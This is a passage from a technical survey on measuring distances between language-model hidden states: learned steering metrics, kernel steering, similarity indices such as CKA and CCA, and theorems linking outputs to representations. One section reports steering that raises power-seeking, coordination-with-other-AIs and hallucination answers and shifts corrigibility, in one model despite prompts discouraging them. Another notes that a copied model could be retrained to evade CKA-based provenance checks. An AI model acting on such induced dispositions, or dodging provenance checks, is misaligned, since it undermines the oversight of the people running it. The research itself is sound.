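Every path ends at the average state for the target answer, and the metric affects only the points in between. The missing straight line, one that replaced the whole state, would therefore have given the target the same final probability as the learned path. So the improvement from 0.049 to 0.202 on weekdays comes entirely from replacing more of the state.

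The energies depend on the route, so they could reflect the metric. To check the encoder, Oozeer and colleagues computed the exact output pullback on weekdays and used the same solver to search for paths under it. The exact and learned metrics gave the same results to every printed digit: an energy of 0.0085, a weekday as the most likely token at every point, a final target probability of 0.202, and the target as the most likely final token in 76.2% of cases. The last two had to agree because the endpoints were the same. On average, matching points on the two paths differed by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints.

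Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the encoder is a sound substitute for the exact metric. But the paths would also agree if both had stayed close to the straight line where the search began, and Oozeer and colleagues don't report how far the paths were from that line. There are two reasons to suspect that they stayed close. First, encoder distances had a correlation of 0.93 with the target distances, which is good but hardly enough to explain a 0.2% match between paths. Second, the encoder was trained on 823 weekday states, which can differ from one another in at most 822 independent directions. Training therefore left its response undetermined along at least 3,274 other directions, while the exact metric has a definite value in each.

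The solver also makes small deviations more likely. When it updates a point, it holds the metric fixed, which omits the part of the gradient that pulls a path towards regions where lengths are shorter. Under a density metric, which weights all directions equally at each state, a path that started straight would therefore stay straight. A pullback metric weights directions unequally, so it can still bend the path, but the solver may stop well before reaching the shortest path.

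Oozeer and colleagues also trained encoders in the 64-dimensional subspace. They trained 15 for weekdays and completed tests of seven for months. Some learned Hellinger distances between outputs, while others learned a distance based on random walks between neighbouring hidden states, which requires no outputs. For each task, one encoder learned only to reconstruct the states. The weight on the distance loss ranged from 0.1 to 500. All 22 produced almost exactly the same energy as the straight line, and the same final target probability. We would expect this if the solver hardly moved the paths, or if the replaced components had too little influence for the route to matter.

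Oozeer and colleagues attribute the result to using the full space and training on outputs. Their comparison can't separate the two, because they report no full-space encoder trained without output distances. It also doesn't show that 64 dimensions are too few to learn a useful metric, because the encoders trained on Hellinger distances in the subspace also had only two output coordinates, while the full-space encoder had seven for weekdays.

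The target distance may explain the high energy on ages better than a poor encoder does. Under Hellinger distance, the shortest route from age 20 to age 80 has a length of at most 1.11 and shifts probability directly from one age to the other, without passing through the ages between. The outputs along the learned paths covered an average length of 1.10 and passed through 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 8.1 and 95% along the spline. Energy is lower for paths closer to the curve through all the ages, so even a perfect encoder of Hellinger distance could score badly. A path near the straight line might make the same jump, so these figures don't show how far the solver moved the learned paths from that line.

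Unlike a density metric, an encoder's pullback metric makes steps away from the training states shorter, because the encoder compresses those directions. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* cites the same compression but concludes that it makes those steps longer. Oozeer and colleagues ran into this problem with a second solver, a network trained to produce whole paths at once. Its paths strayed far from the straight line, which they attribute to the lack of a sufficient constraint to keep the paths near the data.

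The learned metric saved less time in practice than in theory. A pass through the remaining layers takes an estimated 1,000 times as much computation as a pass through the encoder, but finding a path took about three minutes with the exact metric and 30 seconds with the learned one. Only about three layers remain after layer 28. At earlier layers, the exact metric would need more computation, so a learned metric would save more, but it would also have to approximate more of the network.

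### Why the spline lost its advantage

In the original experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, the spline had about a third of the straight line's energy on weekdays, but Oozeer and colleagues found no difference between the two. The absolute figures aren't comparable, because the original experiments summed over 50 points and the later definition is an integral along the path. The disappearance of the gap still needs explaining.

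The original study replaced more of the state for the straight line than for the spline, while the later one replaced 64 components for both. This difference may have contributed to the spline's original advantage for months and ages, which had 84 and 909 prompts, but it can't explain the advantage for weekdays or letters. The states of the 49 original weekday prompts differ in at most 48 directions, so 64 components hold all their variation. The steered prompts came from the same 49, so replacing those components had the same effect as replacing the whole state. The same is true of the 48 letter prompts, so in both tasks the spline's advantage came from its route.

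The later study's larger set of prompts is a more likely reason. With 21 wordings of each weekday question, some of the 64 leading components probably describe wording instead of the answer. Steering leaves everything outside those 64 components as it was in the original prompt. A weekday was the most likely token at only 4% of points along the straight line and 5% along the spline, so steering along either path gave little control over the output. The later study also used the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which may begin its answers differently.

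The route still had some effect. The spline passed through 82% of the intermediate months, although its energy was slightly higher than the straight line's. Energy includes the probability of all tokens outside the task, so if most of the probability stays on those tokens, the order in which a path visits the months barely affects the score. The later result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, but it shows that the spline's advantage depends on the prompts, the model and the subspace.

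### Kernels

A kernel is a function k that scores how similar two states are, and defines a distance between them:

d_k(h, h′)² = k(h, h) − 2k(h, h′) + k(h′, h′)

The kernel distance is the squared Euclidean distance between two states after a nonlinear map into a larger space. The kernel lets us calculate this distance without computing the map. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used the kernel (h · h′ + γ)^p, with p equal to 2 or 3. They found the main directions of variation in the larger space, moved each state along the line between two class averages there, and mapped the result back approximately. Equal steps in the larger space become steps of different lengths and directions in activation space.

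The kernel contains no information about outputs. With p = 2 and γ = 1, the toy model's two steps of 0.1 from (0, 0) both have a kernel length of 0.142, although one produces 133 times the KL divergence of the other. Any link to behaviour must come from the labelled examples that define the two classes.

Raval and colleagues compared this method with linear steering on eight behaviours and traits in two small models. The method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering, but it raised the rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for linear steering. Its largest gain was for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) in Phi-3.5-mini, where it produced an increase of 93 points, compared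 with 2 for linear steering. Linear steering moved none of the four multiple-choice behaviours in that model by more than 3 points, so the baseline may have been unusually weak.

They also trained an ensemble of variational autoencoders, networks that compress states into a random code and decode it again. They measured paths between codes by the Euclidean length of the decoded paths in activation space, then divided the length of the shortest path by the straight-line distance between the codes. They took ratios far from 1 as evidence that activation space is curved, but the two lengths are in different units. A decoder that multiplied every code by 5 would give a ratio of 5 in a flat space, and a linear decoder that stretched some axes more than others would give a range of ratios. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses a ratio of path length to Euclidean distance to predict when curved steering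 will help. In its example of a low ratio, the path that follows the data nearly coincides with the straight line.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the Euclidean distance between two states grows. The kernel distance therefore ranks pairs of states in the same order as Euclidean distance. The method scores a state by its average similarity to examples of the target behaviour minus its average similarity to examples of the opposite, and moves the state in the direction that raises the score fastest. Nearby examples count most, so the direction depends on the starting state. With the dot product h · h′ as the kernel, the direction is the same for every state, and the method reduces to adding the difference between the average states of the two sets of examples.

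The tests covered six behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with a system prompt that discouraged it. No method had much effect on two of them. The table gives the average probability of the target answer for the other four, on 50 test questions each.

| Behaviour | Linear steering | Curveball steering | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian kernel, approximated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% | 42.2% |
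| Corrigibility | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% | 51.8% |
| Hallucination | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% | 55.3% |

Curveball steering beat linear steering on two behaviours and lost on two. Abdullaev and colleagues caution that they used far fewer states than the 1,500 to 2,000 to which Raval and colleagues fitted it. The Gaussian kernel did best of the three full methods on all four behaviours, but replacing it with an approximation based on 64 reference states improved the results for two of them, by more than 8 points for corrigibility. Each version had its own best layer and strength, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the approximation, but it does suggest that a more faithful kernel distance doesn't reliably give stronger steering.

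### Sparse features and generative models

A sparse autoencoder also provides a learned distance between two hidden states, measured between their latent activations. The latents that differ show which candidate concepts changed. However, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct states, not outputs, and an unweighted distance counts equal changes in any two latents equally. Weighting each latent by its effect on the output would give the Fisher metric, or an approximation to it.

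Generative models learn which states are likely. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a language model's hidden states and uses it to keep steered states close to natural ones. The training uses neither labels nor the language model's outputs, so a distance based on such a model would measure how natural a path is, as the density metric does. Measuring how much the output changes along the path would still require a separate test.

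## Similarity indices and how they mislead

Unlike the metrics described so far, a similarity index compares two whole sets of hidden states, which may come from different models or from different layers of one model. Researchers record both sets on the same n inputs and store the states as the rows of two matrices, X with p columns and Y with q. They then subtract each column's mean (centring) and reduce the two matrices to one number.

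People use similarity indices to argue that two networks have learned the same thing, or that one model is a copy of another. The indices are computed only from the hidden states, so they don't measure what later layers do with those states.

### The main indices

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The index is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. One variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions along which each set varies least. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the states in X.

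Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. If we first scale both matrices so that their squared entries sum to 1, the squared distance is

d² = min ‖Y − XQ‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where Q can be any rotation or reflection

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of singular values. The result runs from 0 to 2. If the sets have different widths, we can pad the narrower one with zeros.

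Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most widely used index:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Equivalently, we can compute CKA by making an n × n table for each set, containing the inner products between the states of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Neighbour-based indices use only nearby states. For each input, we list the k inputs with the nearest states in X and the k nearest in Y, then divide the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. The Jaccard similarity is the average of this ratio over all inputs.

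The table shows which changes to one set leave each score the same.

| Index | Rotating or reflecting all states | Multiplying all states by one positive number | Adding one vector to all states | Applying any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Procrustes, after scaling | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
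| Neighbour overlap | Same | Same | Same | Can change |

An index gives a perfect score to two sets related by a change marked "same", so the choice of index determines what counts as the same. In the toy model, multiplying the second coordinate by 100 and adjusting the unembedding leaves every output unchanged. Comparing the states before and after this change gives a perfect CCA of 1, a linear CKA of 0.04 and a squared Procrustes distance of 1.51 out of 2.

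*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute over which transformations of the hidden states a similarity index should ignore. One side argues that multiplying the states by any invertible matrix should not change the index, because the next layer can undo the multiplication. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed linear CKA for comparing networks, showed that such an index is useless when the states have more coordinates than there are inputs. For example, 200 states with 4,096 coordinates each are normally linearly independent, so some invertible matrix turns them into any other 200 independent states. CCA ignores such transformations, so it gives a perfect score even to unrelated models.

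Linear CKA avoids this problem, but its value can change even when the network's outputs stay the same, for example when an analyst merges a transformer's normalisation gains into the next weight matrix.

### One input can decide the score

Suppose X and Y have one column each. On 99 of 100 inputs, the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. On the last input, both equal 100. For single columns, linear CKA is the squared correlation. Each feature has a mean of 1 over all 100 inputs, so after centring the products sum to 10,000 − 100 = 9,900, and the squares of each feature sum to 10,099 − 100 = 9,999. This gives

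CKA = (9,900 / 9,999)² = 0.98

Without the last input, CKA would be 0. CCA fails in the same way, with a correlation of 0.99, as does Procrustes, with a squared distance of 0.02. If the ordinary values are independent, the ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance overlap by only about 0.06, as expected by chance.

An outlier in only one of the sets has the opposite effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of states with a copy in which they moved a single state x further and further away. They proved that linear CKA approaches

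[1/(n − 1)] × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √PR

where PR is the participation ratio of the states' covariance matrix, calculated from its eigenvalues in the same way as the participation rank of the Fisher metric. With 10,000 inputs, a state of typical length and a PR of 100, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the states are identical. The move need not affect the output either, because the next layer cannot respond to a direction that is perpendicular to all its weight vectors.

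In a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, moving just one of 10,000 states lowered centered kernel alignment (CKA), although the state had to move very far. Moving a whole class away from the others also lowered CKA to nearly 0, yet the same linear classifier sorted the states with over 90% accuracy both before and after the move.

Such outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work on large image networks whose later layers all looked similar under CKA because a few dominant inputs had caused the high scores.

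### Choosing the score in advance

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores. They added one term to the training loss that rewarded a target pattern of scores between its layers, and another that kept its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4% when they raised the CKA between the first and last layers, and by the same amount when they lowered the CKA between all layers. They also made the grid of scores resemble a carrot or a goblin, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. In one of the retrained networks, the optimiser had moved part of one class far from everything else, much as in their theorem.

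The states really had changed, so CKA described them correctly, but its score can mislead anyone who infers function from it. Davari and colleagues say that many applications never involve the transformations they studied, and that the danger is greatest when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. One example is testing whether a model was copied, because whoever copied it could retrain it to lower the score.

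High scores can also mislead without any manipulation. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained one. The three networks had very different filters, and simple classifiers trained on their hidden states showed that the features were not equally useful.

### Testing indices against function

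*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) sets two requirements for a similarity index. The index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stay nearly constant under changes that do not (specificity).

One test of specificity compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better and distinguished the matching layer from layers three steps away.

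To check sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those with the least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two models trained from different seeds. They also measured how accurately a linear probe could classify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Index | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy, before and at detection |
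|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 80% → 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 80% → 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 80% → 63% |

CKA responds so late because it depends on squared variances, so the directions of greatest variance dominate it, whatever their effect on the output. In the toy model, the second coordinate has only 1/400 of the variance of the first on ordinary inputs. Deleting it gives a squared Procrustes distance of about 1/400 but lowers CKA by only about half of (1/400)², to 0.999997. If C's unembedding row were (0, 30), the same deletion would cut C's probability at (0, 0.05) from 69% to 33%.

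Ding and colleagues then ranked pairs of networks or layers by each index and by how much the two in each pair differed in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations between the two orders for some of their tests.

| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed of BERT | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and seed | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
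| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The high figures in the first row are the easiest to achieve, because probe accuracy and the states both change strongly with depth. In the third row, the indices predicted differences on unusual sentences from states recorded on ordinary ones, which is a real success. On the numerical test, most correlations were not significantly different from zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies in the last tests may have varied too little for a correlation to show, whereas those in the third row ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

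Accuracy is also a coarse measure of function, since two networks can make equally many errors on different inputs. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compared outputs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. It tested 24 indices on 14 network architectures that classified images, text or points in a graph. The table gives rank correlations for one architecture and one dataset per input type, with networks that differed only in their seed. A positive value means that networks with more similar hidden states, as measured by the index, also tended to have more similar outputs or accuracies.

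| Index | Outputs: graphs | Outputs: text | Outputs: images | Accuracy: graphs | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 |

For text, CKA tracked differences in outputs moderately well but did not track differences in accuracy. Even Jaccard similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.54, leaves about 70% of the variation in the ranking of outputs unexplained.

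Four further tests measured whether an index could separate networks or layers that the researchers had made different on purpose. In one, they trained networks on data with artificial shortcuts, features that revealed the right answer to varying degrees. CKA separated the groups perfectly for the image classifier, with a score of 1.00, but scored 0.38 for the text classifier. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. All the text models were fine-tuned classifiers, so its first place for text may not hold for models that write long answers.

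### Too few inputs

CKA is biased upwards when the states have many coordinates and there are few inputs. The diagonal of each table of inner products compares every input with itself, so its entries are always positive. In high dimensions, unrelated states are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries are small by comparison. Both tables then look like the identity matrix, and the cosine between them is close to 1.

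Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random states. When both sets have p coordinates, it reduces to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

For unrelated random states with 4,096 coordinates, the similarity index is 0.95 with 200 inputs and still 0.29 with 10,000. The bias is smaller for real hidden states because they vary mostly along fewer directions. If they behaved like random states with 50 coordinates, the index for 200 inputs would be 0.20.

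*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reviews methods for checking whether one language model derives from another. One of them, REEF, computes CKA from 200 samples. The paper finds that CKA can substantially overstate similarity with this few samples, and that a debiased version effectively corrects this.

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal entries and adjusts the centring to match. It runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated sets. Murphy and colleagues also recommend a shuffled baseline, which means recomputing the score after shuffling the rows of one set so that they no longer match the inputs. They compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity. For magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was as high after shuffling as before, so it did not reflect any response to particular images. For brain scans, it was only slightly higher before shuffling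 than after. Debiased CKA was about 0 for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched scans.

Neither repair deals reliably with outliers. In the example with one shared value of 100, debiased CKA is about 0 because debiasing removes the last input's comparison with itself, which had produced the whole score. But if two of the 100 inputs share that value, debiased CKA returns to 0.98 because it still counts their comparison with each other. A shuffled baseline does not reveal even the single outlier. About 99% of shuffles separate the two representations' extreme values and bring CKA close to 0, so the original 0.98 looks highly significant even though the representations match only on that input.

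### Comparing order instead of size

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes indices that use only the order of distances. The triplet index is the share of cases in which "input A is closer to B than to C" is true in both sets of representations or false in both. The quadruplet index is the equivalent share for "A is closer to B than C is to D". For unrelated sets without ties, both indices have an expected value of 0.5, regardless of the number of inputs or coordinates. On such data, ordinary CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA ranged over almost the entire scale as the numbers of inputs and coordinates varied.

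An outlier can affect only the triplets that include it. In the shared-value example, 97% of triplets exclude the last input, and the triplet index is about 0.51 if the ordinary values are independent. Soares and colleagues also moved 2% of the states in one of two identical sets. The triplet index cannot fall below about 0.94 however far those states move, but CKA fell almost to 0, as did two neighbour-based indices. For those two indices, the researchers had chosen neighbours by inner product, which makes a very long vector a close neighbour of many other states. Neighbour lists based on Euclidean distance don't have this weakness.

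Ordinal indices avoid outliers by discarding the size of distances, so they can miss large changes in distance. Soares and colleagues give an example with four points at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large. Moving the last point to D + 1 leaves the triplet index at 1 but lowers the quadruplet index to 1/3. This drop depends on exact ties. If the point moves to D + 1.01 instead, every comparison has the same answer as before and both indices are 1, although the gap between the last two points has nearly halved.

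For a practical test, Soares and colleagues used three CLIP models, which match images with text. Accuracy rose with model size, from 63.3% to 68.1% to 75.4%, and both ordinal indices of similarity between the image and text states rose with it. CKA fell from the second model to the largest. They link the drop to the largest model's greater width, 768 coordinates instead of 512. But the bias from having too few inputs would raise CKA as width grows, so it can't explain the drop.

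### Similar states, different predictions

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) is the most direct challenge to using similarity indices as evidence about behaviour. It studied image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image designed to cause errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the states in the penultimate layer became more similar across models on all four indices as robustness increased, but the models agreed less often on the class of an image.

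They then divided the images into those on which two models agreed and those on which the models disagreed. The models' hidden states were more similar for the second group according to CKA, Procrustes and a measure of topology. The Jaccard index, with ten neighbours, was lower for that group, but by less than one neighbour. Each score depends on the spread of the images in its group, so the unexpectedly higher similarity may partly reflect which images fell into each group. Even so, no index differed enough between the groups to explain the disagreement.

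The disagreement seems to have come from the last layer. Replacing each model's classifier with a new one trained on the same states made the models agree more often. Similar states made similar predictions possible, but the original classifiers used the states differently. An index calculated one layer before the output could not detect this difference.

The link to behaviour also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. CKA between models correlated strongly with differences in their performance on datasets from a single domain. The correlation varied widely for mixed datasets and was consistently low for specialised ones, such as those of medical images.

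Noise in the training data can lower a score as well. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a simple linear network with α training examples per input coordinate, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. When α is above 1, it is

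ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

where SNR is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. With α = 2, the correlation is 0.50 for an SNR of 1 and 0.83 for an SNR of 5. It falls to 0 as α approaches 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly. More data can therefore make two networks less alike before it makes them more alike. In an image classifier, they found a similar dip, and noisier labels reduced the match between states. A low score between two models may thus reflect noisy or scarce data instead of different ways of solving the task.

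The linear network is weak evidence for Umar and Laio's further conclusion that alignment is decoupled from performance. They draw this conclusion because, above α = 1, the network's test error is the same at every SNR. Their formula for this error contains only the noise variance. But the same absolute error is a smaller share of a stronger signal, so the better-aligned networks also predict better when performance is measured by the share of variation explained.

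*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that CKA is not enough to predict transfer, meaning whether training on one task helps with another. Two models can have identical hidden states but need orthogonal updates to their output layers. For a single training example, the gradient for the unembedding is the prediction error, with one entry per vocabulary token, multiplied by the hidden state. If two tasks produce orthogonal errors, their updates are orthogonal even when every state is the same and CKA is 1. The paper's alternative, FisherSketch, compares errors and states together.

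### What a score supports

An index score supports a claim about the geometry of two sets of states on particular inputs. Suppose debiased CKA between two layers is 0.6 on 5,000 prompts and about 0 after shuffling. The inner products between prompts are then more closely related across the two layers than chance would produce. If the score stays similar after we remove the most extreme inputs, the relation doesn't depend on a handful of them. But we can't say that the layers are "60% the same", because CKA values have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out.

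Comparisons between scores are more useful when the index, the inputs and the treatment of bias are the same. A higher CKA between matching layers than between distant ones is reasonable evidence of correspondence, and Kornblith and colleagues recommended CKA for finding such correspondences. Comparing scores across papers is riskier because names and implementations vary, as Cloos, Yang and Cueva warn in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*. For example, Ding and colleagues report the squared Procrustes distance, while Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich convert the unsquared distance to a similarity between 0 and 1. For the rescaled toy model, their conversion gives 0.39, but applying it to the squared distance would give 0.24.

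A similarity score alone, whether high or low, doesn't show whether two models behave alike. The rescaled toy model produced the same outputs as the original even though their CKA was 0.04, while the robust classifiers had similar hidden states but made different predictions. Using several indices, as Davari and colleagues advise, reduces the risk of being misled by the flaws of any one formula. But all of them leave out the later layers, so they can all miss the same differences. Showing that two models behave alike requires comparing their outputs, or how their outputs respond to changes in the hidden states.

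## Whether models that behave alike have similar hidden states

How well a distance between hidden states can track behaviour across models depends on whether models with similar outputs have similar hidden states, and vice versa. If behaviour determined how the states are arranged, a suitable distance would give the same results in every model that behaves the same way. Otherwise, a rule that converts distance into behavioural difference in one model can fail in another with nearly the same outputs.

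The robust image classifiers already showed that similar hidden states don't guarantee similar outputs. Using CCA to compare the unembeddings as well doesn't solve this problem. Suppose we copy the toy model, keep every hidden state and swap the unembedding rows of tokens A and B. The new rows are a mirror image of the old ones, and CCA ignores reflections, so both comparisons give a perfect score. But at (1, 0), the original gives A a probability of 87%, while the copy gives B 87%. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that CCA scores can be perfect for both the final states and the unembeddings of two models whose outputs differ.

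The opposite direction is harder, and the answer depends on whether the outputs are exactly equal or only close.

### Exactly equal outputs

A property of a model is identifiable if the model's outputs determine it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate an earlier theorem about the final hidden state of softmax models. Suppose two models share a vocabulary, have final states with m coordinates, and give the same probabilities on every input x. Call their final states h(x) and h′(x) and their unembedding rows w(a) and w′(a).

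1. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. For a fixed reference token c and any token a, therefore, (w(a) − w(c)) · h(x) = (w′(a) − w′(c)) · h′(x).
2. Choose m tokens for which the differences w(a) − w(c) are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ hold the same differences for the second model. Then Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x).
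3. L is invertible, so h(x) = Ah′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. Since A doesn't depend on x, one linear map relates the two models' states on all inputs.

The theorem's diversity condition requires that such tokens exist and that the first model's states span the whole space. The second part makes A invertible. The condition can only hold if there are more tokens than coordinates, as there are in most language models. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates. The toy model satisfies the condition too, because the differences from C, (2, −0.3) and (−2, −0.3), aren't parallel.

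The theorem adds to the reparameterisation argument that the final states of two models with equal outputs can differ only by an invertible matrix. The Euclidean distances between final states can therefore differ from one model to the other, but matching steps have the same Fisher length in both.

### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the theorem doesn't extend to models whose outputs are only close in KL. For any KL above zero, they can construct two models whose outputs are at least that close but whose final states are far from linearly related.

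In an example with five tokens, the first model's unembedding rows lie at equal angles around a circle of radius ρ, in the order A, B, C, D, E. Every input has a hidden state of length 1 that points towards the row for its most likely token. The second model has the same design, but the order is A, D, B, E, C.

Both models always favour the same token and differ only in the runners-up. When A is the most likely token, the next candidates are B and E in the first model and C and D in the second. As ρ grows, the runners-up lose almost all their probability, so KL approaches zero. The hidden states don't change with ρ. The states for A and B are 1.18 apart in the first model and 1.90 apart in the second, while those for A and C are 1.90 apart in the first and 1.18 apart in the second. The two models therefore rank the distances in opposite orders. If the five answers are equally common, the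 mean CCA correlation between the models' states is exactly 0.

The last two columns give the results of a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues with the same kind of construction.

| ρ | Probability of the top token, five-token example | KL, five-token example (nats) | KL, published simulation (nats) | Mean CCA, published simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.0007 |
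| 12 | 0.9995 | 0.0067 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.99999 | 0.00016 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They also looked for this effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The final state had only two coordinates, and the ten classes formed clusters around the origin. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, so their outputs weren't close. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can arrange their states differently, which is a weaker result than the theorem. Two coordinates also leave room for only a few neighbours per class, which may make rearrangements more common than in wider models.

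### A distance between outputs that does constrain the states

The construction works because KL almost ignores differences between very unlikely tokens. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues replaced KL with a logit distance. They subtract the average logit from each model's logits, then take

d² = the average over inputs of Σ (z(a) − z′(a))²

where z(a) and z′(a) are the two models' logits for token a. They prove that

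mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the first model's logits across inputs. The guarantee is therefore useful when the logit distance is small compared with how much the logits vary. In the five-token example, the logit distance grows from 6.7 at ρ = 3 to 40 at ρ = 18, although KL falls. The bound there is −1 for every ρ, so it correctly promises nothing.

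A small logit distance also guarantees a small KL, since d² is at least twice the KL. The reverse holds only if no token's probability falls below some τ. In that case

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

A corollary bounds a second measure of dissimilarity, d_rep, which is based on the gap between one model's states and the states that the map A from the theorem would predict:

d_rep ≤ (2C |log τ| / √τ) × √KL / σ, where C = √(2m / (k − 1))

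Here k is the number of tokens and σ is the smallest singular value of L over all choices of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 10⁻⁵, because the probabilities sum to 1. At that value, |log τ|/√τ is about 3,600, and KL would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats to guarantee a logit distance of 1 or less. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, and at τ = 10⁻¹⁰, |log τ|/√τ is 2.3 million. A small σ weakens the bound further, and two tokens with nearly identical unembedding rows are enough to bring σ close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is tight up to logarithmic terms, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

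Like the causal distance, the logit distance gives every token the same weight, so it can be large between two models whose text no reader could tell apart. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward copying noise in the logits of unlikely tokens. KL measures behaviour better, but a small KL between two models leaves their hidden states almost unconstrained.

They tested the practical consequences with distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. They trained some students to minimise KL, some to minimise the squared logit distance, and some to minimise the sum of absolute logit differences. The table compares the KL students with the squared-distance students.

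| Dataset | Label accuracy, KL student | Label accuracy, logit student | Mean CCA with teacher, KL student | Mean CCA with teacher, logit student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 48% | 49% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Generated bird images, 33 classes | 93% | 92% | 0.42 | 0.99 |

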